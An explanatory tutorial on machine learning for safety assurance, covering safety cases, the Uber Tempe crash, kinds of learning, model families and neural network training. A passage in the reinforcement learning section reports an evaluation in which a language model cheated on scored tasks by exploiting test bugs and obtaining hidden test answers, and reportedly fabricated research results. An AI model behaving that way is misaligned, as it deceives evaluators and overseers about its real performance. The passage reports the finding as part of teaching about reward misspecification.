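# Machine learning basics for safety: kinds of model, how they are developed, and why deep neural networks are hard to argue safe

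## What a safety argument needs, and what a learned component is

Safety engineering deals with systems that can injure or kill people, such as cars, aircraft and infusion pumps, and with how their makers can show that the danger is small enough to accept. Much of that danger now depends on software. For decades, engineers have had fairly settled methods for programs written by hand. In machine learning, a computer instead fits a function to examples, and nobody writes down the rules that the function follows. The settled methods depend on written rules at nearly every step, so a separate literature, much of it about cars and aircraft, has developed on what to do when there are none.

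In safety engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Suppose a car has automatic emergency braking: a camera films the road, a detector marks the pedestrians in each image, and the car brakes hard if one of them is in its way. One hazard is that the car does not brake for a person. Another is that it brakes hard when nobody is in its way, on a fast road with a lorry close behind. Making the detector more likely to report a pedestrian tends to make the first hazard less likely and the second more likely.

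The risk from a hazard depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It is usually expressed as the product of exposure and severity, as in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car fails to brake for a person once in ten million kilometres, and that one in five of these failures kills someone. The risk is then one death per fifty million kilometres, and engineers can lower it by making failures rarer or the car slower. The car industry's standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but how much risk is reasonable remains a matter of judgement.

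A safety argument is a chain of claims leading to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case is that argument together with its evidence. It should provide "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", a definition that *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) takes from an ISO standard. For the braking system, the conclusion might rest on claims that the detector finds people early enough, that the controller reacts in time, and that the brakes work. Each claim holds only under certain conditions. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD). For a car, they include the type of road, the weather and the time of day.

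The amount of evidence needed depends on what a failure could do, and standards express this as an integrity level. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electrical and electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 adapts the scheme to road vehicles with levels ASIL A to D, which engineers assign according to how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well a driver could prevent it. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL), from E, where a failure has no effect on safety, up to A, where it could bring down the aircraft. Software does not wear out, so for software a higher level mostly means stricter methods of work, with more independent review, more demanding tests and fuller records.

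### The argument for hand-written software

One requirement of the braking system is that the car shall brake fully when the time to collision with a pedestrian falls below 1.4 seconds. A designer refines this into a calculation that divides distance by closing speed and compares the result with the threshold. A programmer then implements the calculation in a few lines of code. The team records which line implements each design element and which requirement each element serves. Engineers use this record, called traceability, to find missing functions by looking for requirements that no code implements. They also use it to find code that serves no requirement and may therefore do something nobody asked for.

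People check every step. A reviewer will ask what happens to the division when the closing speed is zero. A tester tries values on both sides of the threshold. At 10 metres per second, the brakes should trigger for a pedestrian 13 metres away but not for one 15 metres away. At the highest assurance level for aviation software, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

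These few tests are strong evidence because people can read the code. Anyone who has seen the comparison knows that the program will treat 12 metres the same way as 13, so one test stands for a whole range of inputs. The method does not make software perfect, and much of the evidence it produces shows how carefully people worked without measuring the failure rate, but it does give a reviewer somewhere to look for mistakes.

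### What changes when an optimiser sets the parameters

However, nobody knows how to write the requirement for the detector upstream of that calculation in terms of its input. A camera image is a grid of numbers, and no list of rules about those numbers picks out people in raincoats, behind parked cars or in wheelchairs while leaving out statues. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

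Developers work around the gap with examples. They collect images, have people draw boxes around the pedestrians, and choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An optimiser, which is an ordinary program, then changes the parameters until the function's outputs are close to the boxes people drew. The resulting function is a model. In a system like this one, it is usually a deep neural network, which is made of many layers of simple units. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data.

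Training also uses a different notion of risk. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, the standard measures of error give every example the same weight. Unless the developers change the weighting, missing a child ten metres ahead adds no more to the measured error than missing a distant person on the far pavement.

The braking system therefore combines a learned detector, which outputs that a person is 13 metres ahead, with hand-written code that determines how the car responds. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then a safety specialist at Bosch, described what can go wrong where the two meet. A network might give a region of one video frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian, then give the same region 26% for pedestrian and 67% for road sign in the next frame, which looks identical to a human. Burton's figures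 are illustrative, not measured. The car's response depends on how the hand-written code handles the two results. It may average them, use the newer one or start again from nothing.

Aviation engineers have given the most compact account of how learned software conflicts with older methods. SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, formed a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019 (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviews whether existing standards are compatible with the way developers typically build learned software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator, summarizes the mismatch as three contrasts.

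- **Knowledge and data.** Conventional engineering starts from written requirements and models. Engineering of a learned component starts from data. If the training images contain nobody pushing a bicycle, a reviewer has no faulty sentence to find, only an absence among a great many pictures.
- **Readable and unreadable design.** People design conventional software for other people, who can explain and audit it. They cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model, even with every parameter in front of them.
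- **Traceable and untraceable detail.** Conventional source code traces to functional requirements. In a learned component the machine produced the low-level design, and no single parameter answers to "detect pedestrians at night".

The program that trains the network and the code that runs it in the car are still conventional software, which engineers can trace and review as before. The component as a whole can also have requirements, such as a minimum share of pedestrians it must find within 40 metres. Many hand-written systems, too, have grown too large for any one person to understand. The committee identified a more specific problem, which is quite serious for a safety case: engineers cannot trace requirements into the model, or read it in the way that let one test stand for many. The committee's draft standard for machine learning was correspondingly cautious. As of August 2025, it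 covered only models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to DAL C, the middle of the aviation scale.

### Harm without a fault

ISO 26262 covers departures from specification, such as a broken wire or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person even when its wiring is intact and its code is correct. The car industry has a companion standard for such cases, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The standard, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into incomplete requirements and technical limitations.

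The standard describes harm as the end of a chain:

1. A component has a functional insufficiency, which may lie dormant for years.
2. A triggering condition, some particular circumstance on the road, activates it.
3. The component gives a wrong output.
4. The wrong output contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle.

In an example from Abrecht and colleagues, a network's training data does not include a certain kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network fails to recognise such a sign on the road, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for a different one that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops. Whether a wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour depends on the rest of the system, where engineers can add safeguards.

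Nothing in the chain requires a learned component. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) gives the example of a car behind a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors have only a restricted view of the truck's load, which is a performance insufficiency, and the designers specified an inadequate manoeuvre for dodging a falling load, which is an insufficiency of specification. Because of the restricted view, the car does not increase its distance from the truck, and this is the hazardous behaviour. According to the paper, such omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviour. They are also easy to overlook in a log, since a car that fails to slow down looks much like a car driving normally.

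### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system had cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It had the woman in view for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian.

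| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
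| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane; collision imminent |

The middle column is the closest thing here to a learned component's output, but the NTSB's technical description does not identify which modules Uber had trained and which it had programmed. Developers commonly use neural networks to classify objects from sensor data, so the unstable labels probably came from one. The NTSB did not establish why the labels changed.

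The entries in the right-hand column result at least as much from rules that the NTSB describes as matters of design. When an object's classification changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore treated the woman as a new object each time her label changed, and its prediction usually fell back to "static". If it had kept the old positions, it would have had the track of something moving sideways towards the SUV's lane, whatever the label. The software also assigned a vehicle the goal of following its lane, but assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from her observed speed, which required it to keep classifying her as a pedestrian, and its classification of her was never stable.

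If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the vehicle brake when nobody was there. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this could still prevent the collision. In this case it could not, so the system sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the vehicle gradually. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

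Under ISO 21448, the unstable classification seems to be a performance insufficiency and the missing goal an insufficiency of specification. A person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk triggered both. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so a search for broken parts would have found nothing. The car was also within its ODD. It was on a mapped route, on a dry road, and within Uber's 45 mph limit for such tests, and Uber allowed testing at night. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training prepared them for it. Uber knew the triggering condition well but had not turned it into a software requirement.

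The NTSB nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent it. They treated her distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation that rarely fails, and named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of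 the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber later changed the software's rules so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the delay, even where braking could only soften the impact. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. We can't tell from this result how much of the fault lay with the classifier, because the newer version also classified her correctly, from about 88 metres away. A simulation with the old labels and the new rules would have separated the effect of the rules from that of the classifier.

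## Kinds of learning and kinds of model

Developers have no written rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so they give the optimiser that trains a detector a loss, which is a number measuring how wrong the model's outputs are. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes training as the search for a model that minimises this number. To compute it, developers compare the outputs with answers that people supplied, regularities in the data, a hidden part of the data, or a score for behaviour. Their choice takes the place of the missing specification, and its flaws tend to carry over to the model.

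### Labels

In supervised learning, each training example is an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, the answer the model should give. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The function ℓ measures the error on one example. In classification, the label is a category such as "pedestrian", and the model outputs a probability for each category. The usual ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the right category, so ℓ is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. In regression, the label is a quantity such as the distance to a pedestrian, and ℓ is often the squared difference between the prediction and the label, so ℓ is four times as large for an error of two metres as for an error of one. A pedestrian detector does both, since it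 has to classify what is in a box and place the box's corners.

Developers can check a supervised learning model by comparing its outputs with the labels on examples kept out of training. No other kind of learning offers such a direct check, which may be why safety work tends to start with supervised learning. For instance, SAE International's 2024 taxonomy of AI techniques for aviation singles it out.

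The check is only as reliable as the labels. Suppose annotators are told to draw boxes around people who are walking or standing, so they leave out people in wheelchairs. The detector then learns to ignore wheelchair users. If the same annotators labelled the test images, each of these misses is scored as correct, and the fault will not show until somebody compares the labels with the people who were actually on the street.

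### Structure in the data

Unsupervised learning has no labels. One of the oldest methods, k-means, sorts inputs into k groups by choosing k centres μ₁, …, μₖ that minimise

J = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − μⱼ‖²

which is the total squared distance from each input to its nearest centre. The algorithm assigns every input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats. Neither step can increase J, so the process settles, though not always on the best grouping. A team with a million unlabelled road scenes might use k-means to find out which kinds of scene are rare.

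An autoencoder is a neural network that squeezes an input into a short list of numbers, e(x), and then rebuilds the input from that list. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

R = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ))‖²

A short list cannot hold every detail of an input, so the network learns to keep what ordinary inputs have in common. Engineers use this to detect anomalies. A network trained on normal images tends to rebuild an unusual one badly, and the system raises an alarm when the reconstruction error passes a threshold.

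Developers can compute J or R on new data, but neither measures whether the model has found the structure they care about. k-means may well group road scenes by brightness, which affects every pixel, rather than by whether anyone is in the road. An autoencoder can fail in a similar way. A person lying on a dark road might fill 400 pixels of a two-megapixel image, so the network can reconstruct the road, leave out the person and still have a tiny average error. The image is then not flagged as an anomaly. To find out how often this happens, the team needs examples that someone has labelled as anomalies. Testing therefore requires labels even though training did not, and it covers only the anomalies somebody thought of.

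### Hidden parts of the data

In self-supervised learning, the data supplies its own labels. Developers hide part of each example and train the model to predict it from the rest. Large language models learn in this way from text, which a program first splits into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

This uses the same loss as classification, with the next token as the correct category. Because no one has to label the text, developers can train on far more of it than annotators could read. The same idea works on images if developers blank out patches and train the model to fill them in.

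Here the prediction can be checked against the text that came next. That text may be false, so the characteristic failure is a plausible but false answer. If most pages that give a certain drug dose get it wrong, a model that predicts the wrong dose has a lower loss than one that predicts the right dose. Where the training text had little on a subject, the model still produces a likely-sounding continuation. A low loss is evidence of good imitation, so a safety argument that depends on correct answers needs other evidence that they are correct.

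### Reward

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in a sequence of steps and receives a numerical reward rₜ at each step t. Training looks for a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ]

E is the average over chance events. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The reward measures how well things went, and nobody has to specify which action would have been right.

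Suppose a team trains a braking controller in simulation, with a reward of −1000 for a collision and −1 for each needless emergency stop. Under this reward, a thousand needless stops are as bad as one collision, even if nobody on the team discussed that trade-off. A car that never moves would also get a perfect score. This kind of mistake is called reward misspecification, in which the reward matches what the designers wanted in the cases they had in mind but not in others. To find it, someone has to compare the car's behaviour with what the designers intended, because even a precise measurement of the return doesn't show whether the reward is right.

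In a recent example, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI released it. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An automatic scorer marked the work. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. On some tasks the model had obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer.

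The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. It was about 11 hours when METR counted them as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours), and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

The behaviour appeared in a test, and METR did not trace it to a particular reward in training. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often it occurs. Still, the scorer, like a reward, was an automatic substitute for what the task designers wanted, and it gave credit for solutions they had ruled out. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions in response. OpenAI introduced Sol as its new flagship in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In the card, as quoted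 by R&D World, the company also acknowledged that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

### How general-purpose models combine these methods

Developers usually build a large language model in three stages, each with a different stand-in for the specification.

1. **Pretraining** is self-supervised. The model learns to predict the next token over a very large and varied body of text, including text that no one would want it to imitate.
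2. **Supervised fine-tuning** uses example requests with good responses, which people often write for the purpose. The loss is again the next-token loss, usually computed on the responses only.
3. **Reinforcement learning** then rewards whole responses. In the version with human feedback, people compare two responses, a and b, to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model r, to predict the choice, typically with the formula P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). They then adjust the language model to produce responses that r scores highly, often with a penalty for straying too far from the model of stage two. With automatic feedback, a program checks whether computer code passes its tests or whether a mathematical answer is right, or another model does the grading.

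The reward model is itself learned and has errors of its own. If the people comparing responses tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, r will score confidence highly, and the language model's answers will become more confident without becoming more accurate. A reviewer will find it hard to tell which stage produced a given behaviour, since all three adjust the same parameters.

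Smaller components often have a similar history. Ashmore and colleagues describe transfer learning, in which engineers start from a model that has already worked in a related setting. A team building a pedestrian detector may take a network someone else trained on general images and train it further on its own labelled street scenes. Those scenes are only part of what shaped the network's parameters, and the team may have no record of the rest.

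### Learning before use and during use

A test result is evidence about one function. If developers freeze the parameters before the system enters service, the system runs the function they tested. Ashmore and colleagues distinguish two ways of changing that function later. In offline maintenance, the team collects new data and trains a new model, and can repeat the tests before installing it as an update. In online learning, the system updates its own model while it operates.

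Online learning can adapt a component to conditions that nobody foresaw, but each update produces a new function, and the old test results no longer strictly apply to it. For example, a braking system might treat a press of the accelerator as a sign that it braked by mistake, and adjust itself to brake later next time. In a town where drivers habitually push through crossings, its braking would gradually get worse. A safety argument for this system would have to show either that every function the updates could produce is acceptable, or that some check catches a bad update before it takes effect. This is much harder to argue, and the aviation committee's draft standard excludes such systems.

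Freezing a model's parameters does not always keep its behaviour from changing, however. The output of a language model also depends on the instructions and documents it receives along with a question. The same is true of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks for data in rows and columns. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* that many of these models take the whole labelled training table as part of their input and predict new rows from it without changing their parameters. Editing the table changes the component's behaviour just as retraining does, so the table has to be under the same control as the parameters in a safety case.

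### What a reviewer can read off a model

Developers must also choose a form for the function. Ashmore and colleagues report that engineers base this choice on the type of problem, the amount and structure of the data, and often their personal experience. The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* adds that they must consider how the choice affects assurance. This effect differs a good deal between the main families of model.

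| Family | Form | What a reviewer can read | Where it is still competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b | sign and size of each weight | few examples; effects that roughly add up |
| Decision tree | nested if-then tests | the full path to any output | short rules that people must audit |
| Tree ensemble | sum or average of many trees | which inputs matter most overall | tables, above all large ones or those with many categories |
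| Support vector machine | sign of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b | the training examples that fix the boundary | small data sets with well-separated classes |
| Gaussian process | weighted sum of training labels, with a variance | assumed smoothness; uncertainty at each input | few, costly measurements |
| Deep neural network | many layers, each a weighted sum and a nonlinear step | layout and size, seldom the meaning of a parameter | images, sound, text and, recently, many tables |

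A **linear model** gives each input a weight. If a component uses one to warn of slippery roads from the air temperature, the wiper setting and wheel slip, a reviewer can see from the temperature weight whether warmer air lowers the score, as it should. The weights are less informative when two inputs carry nearly the same information, because training can then raise one weight and lower the other with little effect on the output, and may even give one of them the wrong sign.

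A **decision tree** for the same task might contain the rule "if the temperature is below 3 °C and the wipers are on, warn". An engineer can test both sides of each threshold, much as with hand-written code. This works only for small trees, since a tree 20 questions deep can have over a million endpoints.

**Tree ensembles** give up this readability for accuracy, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes as common practice. A random forest averages the predictions of trees grown on different random samples of the data. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, with Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x), where the new tree hₘ fits the errors that the earlier trees left and η is a small step size. Each tree is still readable on its own, but the output is hard to follow because it combines hundreds of them.

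A **support vector machine** separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, and the weight αᵢ is zero for every training example except those that determine the boundary. A reviewer can check those examples for wrong labels if there are forty of them, but forty thousand would be too many to check.

A **Gaussian process** also predicts from similarity to the training examples, and it states how uncertain it is. Let K be the table of similarities among the n training inputs, k the list of similarities between a new input x and each of them, y the labels, I the identity matrix and σ² the variance of the noise. Then

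mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y  and  variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

Far from all the training data, the similarities in k approach zero for the usual kernels, and the variance rises to its maximum. This is attractive for safety, but the variance is only as trustworthy as the chosen kernel. The standard calculation takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the data makes it take eight times as long.

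### Accuracy on tables

For images, sound and text, the simpler families are rarely competitive. For tables they are a serious option, though the evidence has changed quickly. Boosted trees were long the standard. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 models on 51 data sets they had picked by hand from 1,053. With ordinary tuning, the boosted-tree program CatBoost came first. When they also combined several tuned versions of each model, neural networks did better on average, and on small data sets a foundation model called TabPFNv2 won by a wide margin.

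Newer foundation models have extended that lead. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which makes the model in the first row. They cover the same 51 data sets. The Elo rating is based on wins and losses between pairs of models, and a model rated 400 points above another is expected to win ten times for every loss. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows.

| Model | Elo | Training | Prediction |
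|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and combined | 1474 | 2,951 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1404 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), tuned and combined | 1394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| CatBoost, default settings | 1355 | 5.9 | 0.02 |

The 472-point gap between TabPFN-3.5 and the tuned CatBoost corresponds to odds of about fifteen to one that TabPFN-3.5 wins a comparison. Elo does not measure how much a model wins by, so a boosted tree may lose nearly every comparison and still be accurate enough for the job. It may also be faster in use, as the last row suggests, although the times for the tree programs come from separate measurements.

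These data sets also suit the foundation models because the test rows are a random sample from the same source as the training rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), a paper with at least one author affiliated with Prior Labs, compared 11 models on 142 data sets. Some had "grouped" tests, in which every test row comes from a hospital, country or other source that was absent from training. The foundation models of that time did well on up to 100,000 rows, but conventional trees and neural networks were better on grouped or larger data. Prior Labs reports that its newer model has narrowed these gaps, but says that tuned neural networks still lead on the grouped, time-ordered and large data sets taken as a whole. If engineers train a slippery-road warning on data from twelve car models and install it in a thirteenth, the new car is a source that was absent from training, as in a grouped test.

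Other comparisons give broadly similar results. The newsletter *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reviews a benchmark of 189 classification tasks, on which the current foundation models won about 83% of the time. Boosted trees tended to do better on smaller tables with many categorical columns and on two-class problems with more than about 44,000 rows. Loza and colleagues tested nine foundation models on three data sets in which the test rows differed systematically from the training rows, for example by region or household poverty. They report that performance fell in every case, although their breakdown by type of pretraining includes a few slight improvements. They didn't test tree ensembles, so the study doesn't show which kind of model handles such differences better.

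This evidence has gaps for anyone choosing a model on safety grounds. Neither TabArena nor *Beyond IID* included support vector machines or Gaussian processes, and the newsletter's benchmark left out logistic regression, the linear model for classification. All three benchmarks rank models by predictive performance, and the winners are hard to interpret. TabPFN-3.5, for example, has 220 million parameters. Erickson and colleagues call the contest between trees and deep learning a "false dichotomy" because combinations of both beat either alone, but a combination is even harder to review. A safety case depends more on whether an interpretable model meets the requirement than on whether it ranks first.

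### A classifier that engineers could argue safe

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, published in 2021 by Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, shows how a readable model can help a safety argument. It describes a component that classifies the road as dry or not dry from tyre noise, picked up by microphones in the car's wheel housings. The car adapts its chassis control to the result. The team, from the Fraunhofer research organisation and Porsche, already had a version with no ASIL, because the rest of the system limited how far the car relied on it. They wanted to relax those limits, which made safety depend more on the classifier. The classifier then had one safety requirement, at ASIL B, which was that it must not report "dry" when the road is not dry.

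The only dangerous error is therefore to report "dry" on a road that is not dry. If the classifier reports "not dry" on a dry road, the car just drives more cautiously than it needs to, so the engineers could use "not dry" as the safe answer in every doubtful case. The system combines predictions from several microphones over several moments before it reports "dry", and reports "not dry" when the predictions conflict.

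The model is a form of learning vector quantisation, a supervised method that represents a class by a typical example, or prototype. It works in three steps:

1. Conventional signal processing turns the sound into a list of features, z.
2. A polynomial fitted in training adjusts the "dry" prototype p to the current situation, using additional information about the context.
3. If the distance ‖z − p‖ is within a set threshold, the output is "dry". Otherwise it is "not dry".

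The prototype has the same form as the features, so specialists could judge whether it resembled the sound of a dry road. They also examined the region of feature space that counts as dry and found potential patterns of error. A change in z changes its distance from a given prototype by at most the same amount, so a small change can switch the class of a sound only if it is already near the threshold. Burton and colleagues contrast this with neural networks, in which a small change in the input can change the output drastically. Because the effect of a factor such as tread depth was continuous, the model needed far fewer road tests.

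The environment was harder to analyse, even for such a narrow task. The team listed the properties of tyres, road surfaces and the air that could affect the sound, and found too many combinations to test. They used expert judgement to cut the list, for instance by testing only the smallest and largest tyres. They then checked their assumptions in field tests and revised the list when they found anomalies it did not explain.

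The model's single prototype generalised poorly to new types of road surface, and in some situations the polynomial moved it slightly towards the sounds of a road that was not dry. The model also had no proper measure of its own uncertainty, so the developers proposed adding one, along with a check for unfamiliar inputs. The developers themselves judged the argument convincing, and they recommended an outside assessment. They did not settle what level of statistical performance such a classifier should demonstrate.

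*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* attributes the success to the simple function and the choice of model, which let the team rely on properties they could establish with high certainty. A pedestrian detector has neither advantage. No answer it gives is always safe, since needless braking is also a hazard. A prototype also would not work on raw images, because the same person two steps to the left produces very different pixels. The paper notes that, as of 2023, there was still significant debate about whether anyone could make a convincing safety argument for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection.

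## How a deep neural network computes and learns

A deep neural network passes an image through many layers of small calculations. Each one is simple enough to do by hand, but the network is hard to argue safe because there are so many calculations and because of the way training sets the numbers in them.

### From one unit to a network

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias:

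z = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b

So far this is a linear model. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

Units that take the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. A layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b turns its inputs h into ReLU(Wh + b). Without the nonlinear ReLU step, several layers could compute nothing more than a single layer could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

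In a classifier, the last layer produces a score sₖ for each category, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "cyclist" and 0 for "road" into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These values add up to 1, but that alone doesn't make them reliable measures of confidence. With only two categories, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the difference between the two scores.

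The logarithmic loss that classifiers usually minimise, called cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives a person a probability of 0.1 of being a pedestrian, the loss is 2.3 whether the other 0.9 went to "cyclist" or to "road". Abrecht and colleagues point out that some confusions are much more dangerous than others. Mistaking a person for road is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, but standard cross-entropy does not distinguish between them.

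### One training step by hand

Suppose a tiny network has to decide whether part of an image contains a pedestrian, and it receives only two numbers, 1 and 2. It has two hidden units (units between the input and the output) with ReLU, one output with a sigmoid, and no biases. The correct label is 1, for "pedestrian". The calculation runs forward as follows:

1. The first hidden unit has weights 0.5 and 0.25, so it computes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.
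2. The second has weights −0.5 and 0.5, so it computes −0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. Both results are positive, and ReLU leaves them unchanged.
3. The output weights are 1 and −1, which gives a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
4. The sigmoid turns this score into a probability of 0.622, and the loss is −ln 0.622 = 0.474.

The next step in training is to compute the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Each slope measures how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working back through the layers, multiplying slopes along the way. For a sigmoid with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score is the probability minus the label, here 0.622 − 1 = −0.378. The slope for an output weight is −0.378 times the output of its hidden unit. The slope for a hidden weight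 is −0.378 times its unit's output weight times the input. If a hidden unit's sum had been negative, the slope of ReLU would have been zero, and the unit's weights would not have changed.

Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step downhill: new weight = old weight − η × slope. The step size η, called the learning rate, is 0.1 here.

| Weight | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
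| Hidden unit 1, first input | 0.5 | −0.378 | 0.538 |
| Hidden unit 1, second input | 0.25 | −0.755 | 0.326 |
| Hidden unit 2, first input | −0.5 | 0.378 | −0.538 |
| Hidden unit 2, second input | 0.5 | 0.755 | 0.424 |
| Output, from unit 1 | 1 | −0.378 | 1.038 |
| Output, from unit 2 | −1 | −0.189 | −0.981 |

With the new weights, the hidden units output 1.189 and 0.311, and the score rises to 0.928. The probability of "pedestrian" is now 0.717, and the loss has fallen to 0.333.

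Real training repeats this step many thousands of times. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses the average gradient over a small random batch of examples, because computing it over the whole training set would be slow. Backpropagation makes this practical because it finds all the slopes with roughly as much computation as a few forward passes, however many parameters there are. The weights start at random values, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks, which may be equally accurate but behave differently.

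### Convolution and attention

A two-megapixel colour image has three values per pixel, so a unit connected to every pixel would need six million weights, and what it learned about people on the left of the picture would not help it detect people on the right. A convolutional layer instead applies the same small grid of weights, perhaps three pixels by three, at every position in the image and computes a weighted sum at each. For a colour image, that grid has 27 weights and a bias. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes a convolutional network as an ordinary one with many parameters removed and others forced to be equal. When a person moves to the left, the pattern of outputs moves with them, which was not true of the prototype method. In practice the match is inexact, because sampling an image on a grid introduces small errors. Convolutional layers suit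 a pedestrian detector because people can appear anywhere in the frame and the computer in a car has limited memory.

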